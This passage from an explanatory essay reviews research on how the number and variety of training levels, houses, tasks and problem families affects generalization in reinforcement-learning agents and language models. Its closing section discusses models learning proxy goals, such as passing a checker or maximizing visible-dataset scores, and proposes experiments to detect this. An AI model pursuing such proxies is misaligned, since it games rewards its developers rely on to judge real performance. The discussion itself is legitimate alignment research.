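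−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

which is about 990 for this setting. The worst error of the fit was 9%. The agent had therefore played every level hundreds of times before its behaviour changed.

In the fitted formula, raising α by 0.1 delays the move to phase 2b by about 69 updates. This is puzzling because Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave phase 1, since the corner is then less often the right destination. Some of that incentive may favour going directly to phase 3. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped phase 2b.

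At α = 0, the agent never sees the cheese outside the corner and learns only to go to the corner. At α = 1, it has no reason to prefer the corner and skips the corner-seeking phases. At intermediate values, it may go through those phases before it learns to go to the cheese, so its final policy depends on how long training lasts. The detailed statistics cover α from 0.4 to 0.7, far above the shares at which agents in the walled mazes kept the wrong goal, so they do not show whether the corner-seeking plateau becomes very long, or permanent, when α is 1%.

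### Complexity rises as regret falls

Elliott and colleagues explain the plateaus as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how precisely a network's weights must be set to produce a policy. Take the trained weights and consider all nearby settings whose regret is at most e higher. For small e, the volume of those settings shrinks roughly as

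V(e) ∝ e^λ.

Halving the tolerance e divides the volume by 2^λ. Many weights can vary freely when a policy has a small λ, but all of them must stay close to particular values when λ is large.

To estimate λ, the researchers let the weights move randomly near their trained values, with a pull back towards those values, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. Across 25 runs with the same settings, the estimate averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3. It rose sharply at each transition while regret dropped, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

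The complexity estimate might merely restate the regret in other units. To test this, the researchers checked whether the three pairs of regret and complexity lie on a straight line. In the 23 runs that showed all three phases, they did not (p ≈ 0.0001). The researchers also calculated regret only on levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 are equally good. The complexity estimate was much noisier there, but it still often spiked or changed direction at the transition, so the network was reorganizing while its score on those levels stayed the same.

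However, the measure can also change when behaviour barely does. It declined gradually in the second half of phase 3 although the policy hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to the network learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. They chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced two transitions, so the staircase pattern is less typical than its appearance in 23 of the 25 runs might suggest.

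### The critical sample size

The theory behind this account replaces the real training process with an idealized learner. The learner starts with some weight on every possible setting of the network. After n episodes, it has multiplied the weight of each setting by e^(−nG), where G is the setting's regret, so that settings with high regret lose weight quickly. The point at which it abandons a simple policy follows in four steps:

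1. Near a policy with regret G, only settings whose regret is within about 1/n of G keep most of their weight. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, so the total weight near the policy is about e^(−nG) n^(−λ).
2. Taking the negative logarithm gives a cost, F = nG + λ ln n. The learner concentrates on the policy with the lowest cost.
3. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy, such as going to the corner, and δλ the extra complexity of the better policy, such as going to the cheese. The cost of the simple policy minus the cost of the better one is nδG − δλ ln n.
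4. This difference is negative for moderate n and positive for large n. It changes sign at the critical sample size n*, where

n*/ln n* = δλ/δG.

The values here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that δλ = 20 and that the corner policy loses 0.5 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Then δG = 0.5α, and the critical sample size depends on α as follows.

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | δG | Critical number of episodes (n*) | Distinguishing episodes among them |
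|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 3,200 | 320 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 43,000 | 430 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 527,000 | 530 |

Cutting α by a factor of 100 multiplies the required number of episodes by more than 160, but the number of distinguishing episodes rises only from about 320 to 530. The idealized learner thus needs a roughly fixed number of episodes in which the wrong goal lowers its return, however many ordinary episodes come in between. The long and short runs of Cheese on a Dish suggest the same pattern, since about 10,000 distinguishing levels were enough at two very different shares. If α is 0, δG is also 0, and the learner keeps the simpler policy forever.

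The switch itself is abrupt. In the row with α at 10%, the learner shifts from ten-to-one odds on the corner policy to ten-to-one odds on the cheese policy within about 100 episodes around n*. By the same arithmetic, a learner with a fixed number of episodes would also switch abruptly as α increased. The gradual change in the cheese maps does not necessarily contradict this. If there are many intermediate policies between the corner and the cheese, such as one that picks up cheese on the way, the learner would make many small switches, which together could look gradual.

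### What n counts, and how literally to take it

The n in this formula is the number of episodes the agent has played, not the number of distinct levels. It is 43,000 both for an agent that plays 100 levels 430 times each and for one that plays 43,000 levels once each. The formula therefore describes when a learner stops settling for a simple policy on its training levels, not how many levels it needs before it can handle new ones.

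The predicted numbers also can't be taken literally for real training. The measured complexity of phase 3 exceeds that of phase 2b by about 203, ten times the illustrative δλ. A phase 2b agent fails on about 71% of randomly placed levels, which at α = 0.6 gives it a regret of roughly 0.4. With these values, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 4,200 episodes, fewer than half the episodes in the agent's first update. The agent was still seeking the corner after 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes.

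Part of the discrepancy comes from the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply δG by ten and leave λ unchanged, so n* would fall by more than a factor of ten, although the game would be the same. A larger part probably comes from the difference between the idealized learner and gradient-based training. The learner weighs all settings of the network at once, while training changes a single network in small steps and may have to escape a region where improvement is slow. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between the two remains an open problem, and they test only the qualitative prediction that regret falls and complexity rises in steps.

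The theorem holds at the best policies if no episode can earn more than the optimal return from its starting point. This is true in the grid because nothing is random once an episode begins. For a worse policy on a plateau, the theorem needs a further condition, which has to be checked in each case. The phases in the experiment are evidence for the theory, but the proof does not guarantee them.

### When tasks replace levels

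The same trade-off might explain why adding levels could cause a switch from memorizing to generalizing, although Elliott and colleagues do not apply their formula this way. A policy that memorizes its training levels and one that has learned the game both have almost no regret on those levels, so δG is close to 0 for both and the trade-off favors the simpler policy. The complexity λ of a memorizing policy grows with each level it stores, while that of a general policy stays the same. If each stored level added 0.1 to λ and the general policy had a λ of 300, the memorizing policy would be simpler below 3,000 levels and the general policy simpler above that.

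*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reports a change of this kind in meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn new tasks. Each task applied a different random transformation to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time and had to memorize each task. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to the network's size, as expected if each memorized task takes up a fixed amount of capacity.

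The main networks were instead given a sequence of examples from a task, which they could use to classify the next one. Once both the network and the number of tasks were large enough, the networks switched from memorizing the training tasks to learning from the examples in the sequence. They could then handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including unseen ones, with no change to their weights. The switch needed at least 8,192 tasks. Since that is a power of two, the researchers probably doubled the number of tasks at each step, in which case the true threshold could be anywhere above 4,096.

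These networks had roughly two strategies available, since a network that cannot learn from examples can do little on a new task. CoinRun allows many intermediate strategies. For example, an agent can recognize buzzsaws on any level and still rely on memorized backgrounds to predict how much reward is left. If agents stop relying on each memorized cue at a different number of training levels, the average score rises smoothly. This difference between the two tasks would then explain why only one curve has a visible threshold, but no experiment has tested this by counting how many separate skills a game requires.

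More data can also reduce the training time needed to generalize. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, begins to answer new ones correctly. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) studied grokking in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The time until the switch scaled as the amount of data to the power −2.04 and as the network's width to the power −0.27. Doubling the data would therefore cut that time by about 75%, while doubling the width would cut it by about 17%. The width estimate is based on only three widths.

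If reinforcement learning agents began to generalize only late in training, a sweep with a fixed training length would give misleading results for small training sets, because it would stop before the agents with few levels had switched. The available evidence doesn't suggest that they do. Sonic agents that kept training after 50 million timesteps improved on their training levels but not on the test levels. Hilton and colleagues' agents completed only 74% of unseen CoinRun levels after training on 1,000. If those agents trained for 2 billion timesteps, as their main agent did, they trained eight times as long as the agents in the CoinRun sweep without a late jump. This is weak evidence because their network was smaller than IMPALA-CNN, and a much longer run on a few hundred levels would be a better test.

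*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) ran a finer sweep over the amount of training data, using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The researchers first doubled the training set repeatedly, starting from 500 images, to find where memorization began to drop and where it levelled off. They then trained a separate model at each of 30 evenly spaced sizes between those two points. For MNIST, memorization fell between 4,000 and 32,000 images, a range of three doublings. IMPALA-CNN closed most of its gap in CoinRun over a similar range.

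The training-set sizes in the CoinRun, maze and 2026 Super Mario sweeps are not spaced as closely. One likely reason is computing time, since thirty sizes with four runs each would take about 2,900 GPU hours for a single Procgen game.

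## Does the pattern hold for simulated homes, open-ended worlds and language models?

The pattern holds in part. Agents in simulated homes and open-ended worlds usually do better on unseen tasks after training on more tasks, but the number matters less when the test environments are unlike any the training generator makes. In one comparison, agents trained in 122 realistic houses did better in scans of real buildings than agents trained in 10,000 generated houses. Language models complicate the pattern because they have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Training on a single mathematics problem can raise a model's score on hundreds of others, but gains on unfamiliar kinds of task seem to depend on training on more kinds.

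### Ten thousand generated houses

Household robots often learn in simulation, but until recently simulators contained few homes because artists had to furnish each one by hand or a team had to scan a real one. One widely used collection had 120 scenes and another had 15. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) generates houses automatically. It starts from one of 16 room specifications, such as a house with one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. It then draws a floor plan, adds doors and lights, and furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects. A workstation with four graphics processors generated 10,000 houses in an hour.

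The researchers studied object navigation, in which an agent starts somewhere in a house and has to find a given type of object, such as a bed. Their agent sees only colour images from its camera. Its network combines an image encoder pretrained on captioned images with a recurrent layer that serves as memory.

To measure the effect of training set size, they trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 houses and tested the agents on four other collections without further training. ArchitecTHOR contains ten houses designed by 3D artists, and iTHOR contains single rooms, also designed by artists. RoboTHOR scenes are built from wall panels, and HM3D contains scans of real houses. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent found the object.

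| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 53.0 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 64.9 |

On RoboTHOR and iTHOR, each tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 points, or three to four points per doubling. This is a little less than in Cobbe and colleagues' mazes, and the gains had not flattened by 10,000 houses. On ArchitecTHOR and HM3D, scores fell when the number of houses rose from 100 to 1,000. Agents trained on 10,000 houses did no better on HM3D than agents trained on 100. Deitke and colleagues conclude that test performance increases with the number of houses, which fits RoboTHOR and iTHOR much better than HM3D. They don't report the spread between runs, so some of the dips may be noise.

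Cobbe and colleagues gave every CoinRun agent the same amount of training, whereas Deitke and colleagues stopped training each agent once it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes. Agents with more houses probably needed more training to reach 80%, so part of their advantage may come from the extra training. Unlike the CoinRun test levels, the four test collections also come from outside the training generator, ProcTHOR. Worse performance on them therefore reflects both overfitting to particular houses and differences between generated houses and the test scenes.

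Factors other than the number of houses also affected performance. The team's main agent, trained on the same 10,000 houses, scored 55.0% on RoboTHOR, compared with 44.5% for the agent in the ablation. The ablation left out random changes to the colours and materials of objects and stopped training early, and either difference could explain the gap. The main agent also beat the previous best method, which had trained on RoboTHOR's own scenes and scored 47.0%.

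### A hundred realistic houses

The weak results in the HM3D column suggest that more generated houses do not help much with real ones. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*. They assembled 211 houses that people had designed with an online interior-design tool, mostly as re-creations of real homes, and furnished them with 18,656 models of real objects. They trained object-navigation agents on 122 of these houses and compared them with agents trained on other collections. They trained every agent until its scores stopped improving.

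The researchers tested the agents on HM3DSem, the part of HM3D with labelled objects, and on MP3D, a collection of scanned homes and larger buildings. They also trained agents directly on scans from each collection. The table gives success rates on test scenes, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Number of scenes | HM3DSem (%) | MP3D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTHOR | 64 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ProcTHOR subset | 122 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
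| ProcTHOR | 10,000 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Realistic houses (HSSD) | 122 | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| MP3D scans | 56 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| HM3DSem scans | 145 | 48.1 | 30.8 |

(One passage of the paper gives 12.6% for the realistic houses on MP3D, where its results table has 14.4%.)

Increasing the number of generated ProcTHOR houses from 122 to 10,000 added 3.2 points on HM3DSem, about half a point per doubling. Replacing the 122 generated houses with 122 realistic ones added 9.8 points. Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 generated houses to resemble the realistic ones in floor area, so house size is unlikely to explain the 9.8-point gain.

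They conclude that the benefit of more scenes saturates quickly and that realism then becomes the bottleneck. Deitke and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their HM3D scores were about the same with 100 training houses as with 10,000, while their scores on other collections rose steadily. ProcTHOR and iTHOR use the same object models, so an iTHOR test room looks much more like the training houses than an HM3D scan does. Generating more houses seems to help most on scenes similar to those the generator can produce.

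The designed houses are more realistic than ProcTHOR houses in several ways. They contain about 330 objects each on average, close to the 328 in HM3DSem, while ProcTHOR houses contain 75. Their images are statistically closer to images of real homes than ProcTHOR images are. Objects that stand near each other in real homes also tend to do so in the designed houses, but less so in ProcTHOR. The experiment changed all of these together, so it cannot show whether appearance, number of objects or arrangement mattered most.

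The realistic designed houses were not a better training set for every purpose. Agents trained on them succeeded in 9.6% of episodes in ProcTHOR houses, compared with 80.7% for agents trained on ProcTHOR. Training on 145 scans from the same collection as the test scenes gave 48.1% on HM3DSem, more than twice the score from the designed houses. Performance depends on how closely the training scenes match the test scenes in the ways that affect the task. Similarly, Jestel and colleagues' robot trained on open maps and then crashed in almost every maze.

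Further training on the target scenes removes most of the difference. After fine-tuning on HM3DSem, agents that started with ProcTHOR succeeded in 48.3% of episodes, and agents that started with the realistic houses succeeded in 48.2%. The experiments used at most 122 designed houses because no set of 10,000 realistic houses was available, so they do not show whether that many would be much better.

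### Billions of tasks in XLand

Simulated homes vary in their rooms and furniture, but the task stays the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world, where the task varies too. An XLand task combines a layout of terrain and objects with a game that sets the goals, and sometimes with other players. DeepMind trained agents on a changing selection of these tasks and tested how well they played new ones.

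*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with production rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The rules are often hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between them, while its network weights stay fixed. Its score on the first trial measures zero-shot generalization, and the improvement over later trials measures adaptation.

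To test the effect of the number of tasks, the researchers compared two pools:

- The small pool had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games.
- The large pool had 25 billion tasks, from 50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games.

They trained two sizes of network on each pool for 25 billion timesteps. The smaller network's transformer core had 23 million parameters, and the larger one's had 75 million. For the first 4 billion timesteps, all the agents also learned to imitate the same, already trained agent. After training, the researchers tested the agents on 1,000 tasks that were not in the training pools.

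Agents trained on the large pool scored higher. The gain was clearest at the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of the tasks, so the larger pool helped most with the tasks agents found hard. The larger network gained more than the smaller one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. They report a single training run per setting, having seen little variation between runs elsewhere in the project.

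A rough calculation suggests that the agents that overfit the smaller pool of 200 million tasks played only a small fraction of them. After a filter accepts a task, the agent plays it for 30 episodes of one to six trials, and each trial lasts at most 300 timesteps. If an episode averages 3.5 full-length trials, one task takes about 31,500 timesteps, so 25 billion timesteps cover about 800,000 tasks. Shorter trials would raise that number, but to play all 200 million, an agent could spend only 125 timesteps on each task, or about four per episode.

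Whichever pool the agent trained on, almost every task was therefore new to it, but it had often seen the task's world or game before. With 800,000 tasks drawn from the small pool, it would meet each world about 200 times and each game about 16 times. With the large pool, it would meet each world about 16 times and each game once or twice. On this estimate, the useful comparison is between 4,000 and 50,000 worlds and between 50,000 and 500,000 games, rather than between 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The world and game counts are also much closer to the numbers in the game sweeps. The experiment changed worlds and games together, so it does not show which mattered.

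Another experiment reduced the variety of tasks while keeping their number roughly constant. The researchers replaced the 4,000 worlds with one empty room in which objects could start in 5,000 arrangements, and kept 50,000 games, which made 250 million tasks, more than in the small pool. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. With the varied worlds, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million. The 5,000 arrangements of one room evidently did not substitute for 4,000 different worlds, but the two sets of agents had learned from different teachers and took different tests, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of variety from that of the teacher.

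A large pool can also contain very few tasks of a particular kind. The researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand to compare the agent with people, and both improved with more trials on most of them. One task that people could solve and the agent could not requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so the agent had little chance to learn the skill even with 25 billion tasks.

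### Tens of millions of physics puzzles

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional world out of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. These parts can form a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The researchers trained agents on tens of millions of randomly generated levels for 5 billion timesteps and tested them on 74 levels made by hand.

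Agents solved most of the small handmade levels without having trained on them. They solved fewer of the medium-sized ones, and on the large ones their scores rose slowly and unevenly. The number of training levels was enormous in each case, so it does not explain the difference. Large levels are harder, and random large levels are also more likely to be impossible, which leaves the agent with less to learn from.

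To avoid wasting practice, the training method estimates the agent's success rate p on many random levels and trains on those with the highest learnability,

p(1 − p).

One way to score training levels is to multiply the agent's success rate by its failure rate. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which had worked well in simpler games, did no better than random sampling in Kinetix. Methods for choosing levels may need retesting in each new kind of world.

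The main Kinetix experiments did not vary the number of training levels, so they give little evidence about how many an agent needs. They do show that broad training can make later practice more effective. In one level, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion timesteps. The agent trained on random levels reached it in about 5% of its first attempts, and after a little practice it succeeded reliably. The researchers saw this on only two of the 74 levels. The example is relevant to language models, which also begin reinforcement learning with skills they acquired elsewhere.

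### Problems and families of problems

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes successful answers more likely.

For language models, a single question with a checkable answer corresponds to a level. A family of questions with shared rules, such as Sudoku puzzles or problems about sorting lists, corresponds to an environment, and language model researchers often call it one. Ten thousand Sudoku puzzles are therefore 10,000 levels of one environment. Training on them may teach a model to solve new Sudoku puzzles, but it doesn't ensure that the model can solve crosswords.

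The size of a generator's output can obscure this difference. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present DiscoGen, a generator of research tasks for agents built on language models. In one task, the agent might have to write a new loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, for a program that classifies images. The agent develops its method on some datasets, and the generator scores the method on others that the agent never sees. For one field of machine learning, the number of possible tasks is

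N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

The parts of the formula are:

- The 2 counts the ways to start, either from an empty file or from a working standard method.
- The 3 counts the ways to score the result, by performance, energy use or speed.
- b is the number of versions of the underlying program.
- m is the number of parts of the program that a task can ask the agent to rewrite. Any selection of them makes a task, except the empty one.
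- d is the number of datasets. Each one is visible, hidden or unused, and at least one has to be visible and at least one hidden.

DiscoGen reaches about 100 billion tasks by combining choices. For example, a field with one version, three parts and four datasets yields 6 × 7 × 50 = 2,100 tasks. A fifth dataset raises that to 7,560, but the agent would still be working in the same field, on the same three parts. As in XLand, the number of separate ingredients is a much better guide to variety than the number of combinations.

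### Do more kinds of task help?

Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives before it starts, on different numbers of randomly generated tasks. They left the model's weights unchanged. Prompts tuned on a wider range of tasks did better on new tasks from the same fields and on tasks from fields left out of the tuning.

The gain on new fields is the more interesting result, because a generator that supplies variations on familiar tasks cannot explain it. A plausible reason is that instructions tuned on a few tasks accumulate advice that suits only those tasks, while advice that remains after tuning on many tasks tends to be general. The narrow advice would be similar to a game agent memorizing the clouds. But a prompt is short and the model's weights never changed, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

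In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did change the weights, training a small reasoning model with 3 billion parameters on 400 handmade families of problems together. Each family has a program that generates problems, which get harder as the model improves, and a program that checks the answers. The model's average score on six separate reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original reinforcement learning raised the average by only 0.49 points, while using more than three times as much computation.

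That comparison does not isolate the number of families, because the two kinds of training also differed in their problems and in how they adjusted the difficulty. Larger collections of families consistently improved the model's reasoning beyond the training problems, which is more relevant here. The Agent-World results described earlier suggest the same for models that use software tools. However, the lowest count in that work is a model without this training, so part of the rise in scores comes from training at all rather than from variety.

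Both results roughly resemble the game sweeps, with rising scores and diminishing returns. However, a new CoinRun level follows the same rules as the training levels, while a new reasoning test may share only some of the skills that the training families needed. Improvement on the reasoning test is therefore stronger evidence of general skill, but it is harder to interpret because nobody can say how different the test is from the training tasks.

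### What one example can do

Training on a single problem improved a language model far more than the CoinRun results would suggest. In CoinRun, agents trained on 100 levels failed on a third of the new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one mathematics problem that they had selected. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including this one, gave the same score.

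The model writes many solutions to the one problem, and a program checks their final answers. Training raises the probability of the choices that appeared in the successful solutions, such as setting out the steps in order. The same weights produce the model's solutions to every other problem, so the change carries over to them. One problem can hardly teach the facts and techniques needed for 500 others, but it can make the model more likely to use techniques it already has.

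On this explanation, pretraining supplies the skill and reinforcement learning only brings it out. That fits the difference from the games, because the CoinRun agents began with random weights and had to learn what a platform was from the training levels, while Qwen2.5-Math had already learned from a great deal of mathematical text. The physics car that had to reverse before its jump is a similar case on a smaller scale.

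Statistical theory shows how much this result depends on what came before. Suppose that reinforcement learning could do nothing except choose among eight styles of solution that the model already had. The bound from the discussion of memorization, with one training problem and a 95% guarantee, would then allow a gap of

√( ln(2 × 8 / 0.05) / 2 ) ≈ 1.7,

which is above 1 and so no guarantee at all. Even a tiny set of candidates does not make one example sufficient in general. The result requires something more, namely that a style which works on the training problem also works on most others. That is a property of the pretrained model and of mathematics problems, and nothing in the single example ensures it.

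In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report evidence for the pretraining explanation. They trained a larger model of the same series, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards assigned at random, and its score on the same 500-problem test rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain did not depend on learning which solutions were correct. Random rewards often failed to help models from other series, as one would expect if the gain came from habits specific to the Qwen models' earlier training.

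A language model may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. Goldie and colleagues warn that pretraining text can contain the questions and answers of published tests. A researcher can hold back CoinRun seeds and be fairly sure that the agent has never seen those levels. It is much harder to establish that a language model has never seen a test problem, so a small generalization gap is weaker evidence that the model generalizes.

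The one-example result also gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem, because the training problem, the set of 1,200 and the test all concern mathematics. That 1,200 problems were no better than one is compatible with the gains from 400 families. If pretraining has supplied the skills for mathematics, training on more mathematics problems adds little, but training on other kinds of problem can still bring out or develop other skills.

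A more decisive experiment would vary both counts at once, for example 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 problems from each of 1, 10 or 100 families, with the same total amount of training. It would test each model on new problems from familiar families and from families left out of training, then repeat the procedure with models that had different pretraining. If the pretraining explanation is right, models should need fewer problems in areas where their pretraining was stronger.

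### Which goal does the model learn?

The scores in these language-model experiments do not show which goal a model has learned. A model whose goal is to solve problems and a model whose goal is to pass the checker get the same reward as long as the checker accepts only good solutions. As with CoinRun's coin, adding a thousand more families would not distinguish the two goals if the checker were reliable in all of them.

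More families can still rule out narrower proxy goals. XLand has an enormous number of tasks, and each comes with a description of its goal, which differs from game to game. An agent that ignored the description and always went for, say, yellow objects would fail in most games. Kinetix also has an enormous number of tasks, but the green shape has to touch the blue one in every level, so training cannot distinguish an agent that pursues this goal for its own sake from one that would do whatever it was asked.

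DiscoGen allows a similar comparison in research tasks. An agent may pursue the proxy goal of raising its score on the datasets it can see. The intended goal is a method that also works on new data, and the generator scores the method on hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues found that methods often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the visible ones, so the two goals differ in many tasks. If training rewarded the hidden score, these tasks would be distinguishing levels that nobody had to design.

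DiscoGen can generate tasks that reward the best performance, the lowest energy use or the greatest speed, but its experiments used only performance, to save computation. An agent trained on those tasks could learn another proxy, pursuing performance even when a task rewarded something else, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. More performance tasks would not reveal the problem, so some tasks would need to reward speed or energy use.

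Measuring how variety affects goals would therefore require a different experiment from those that measure skill. Researchers would train language models on different numbers of families and, separately, on different shares of problems where pursuing a chosen proxy loses reward. They would then test the models on unfamiliar problems where the intended goal and the proxy call for different answers, and record which one each model pursued. In the maze experiments, agents often learned the wrong goal when levels that distinguished the two were rare. Pretraining could make language models less vulnerable to this, because it gives them some idea of what people usually want, or more vulnerable, because it also gives them other goals that would fit the same rewards.
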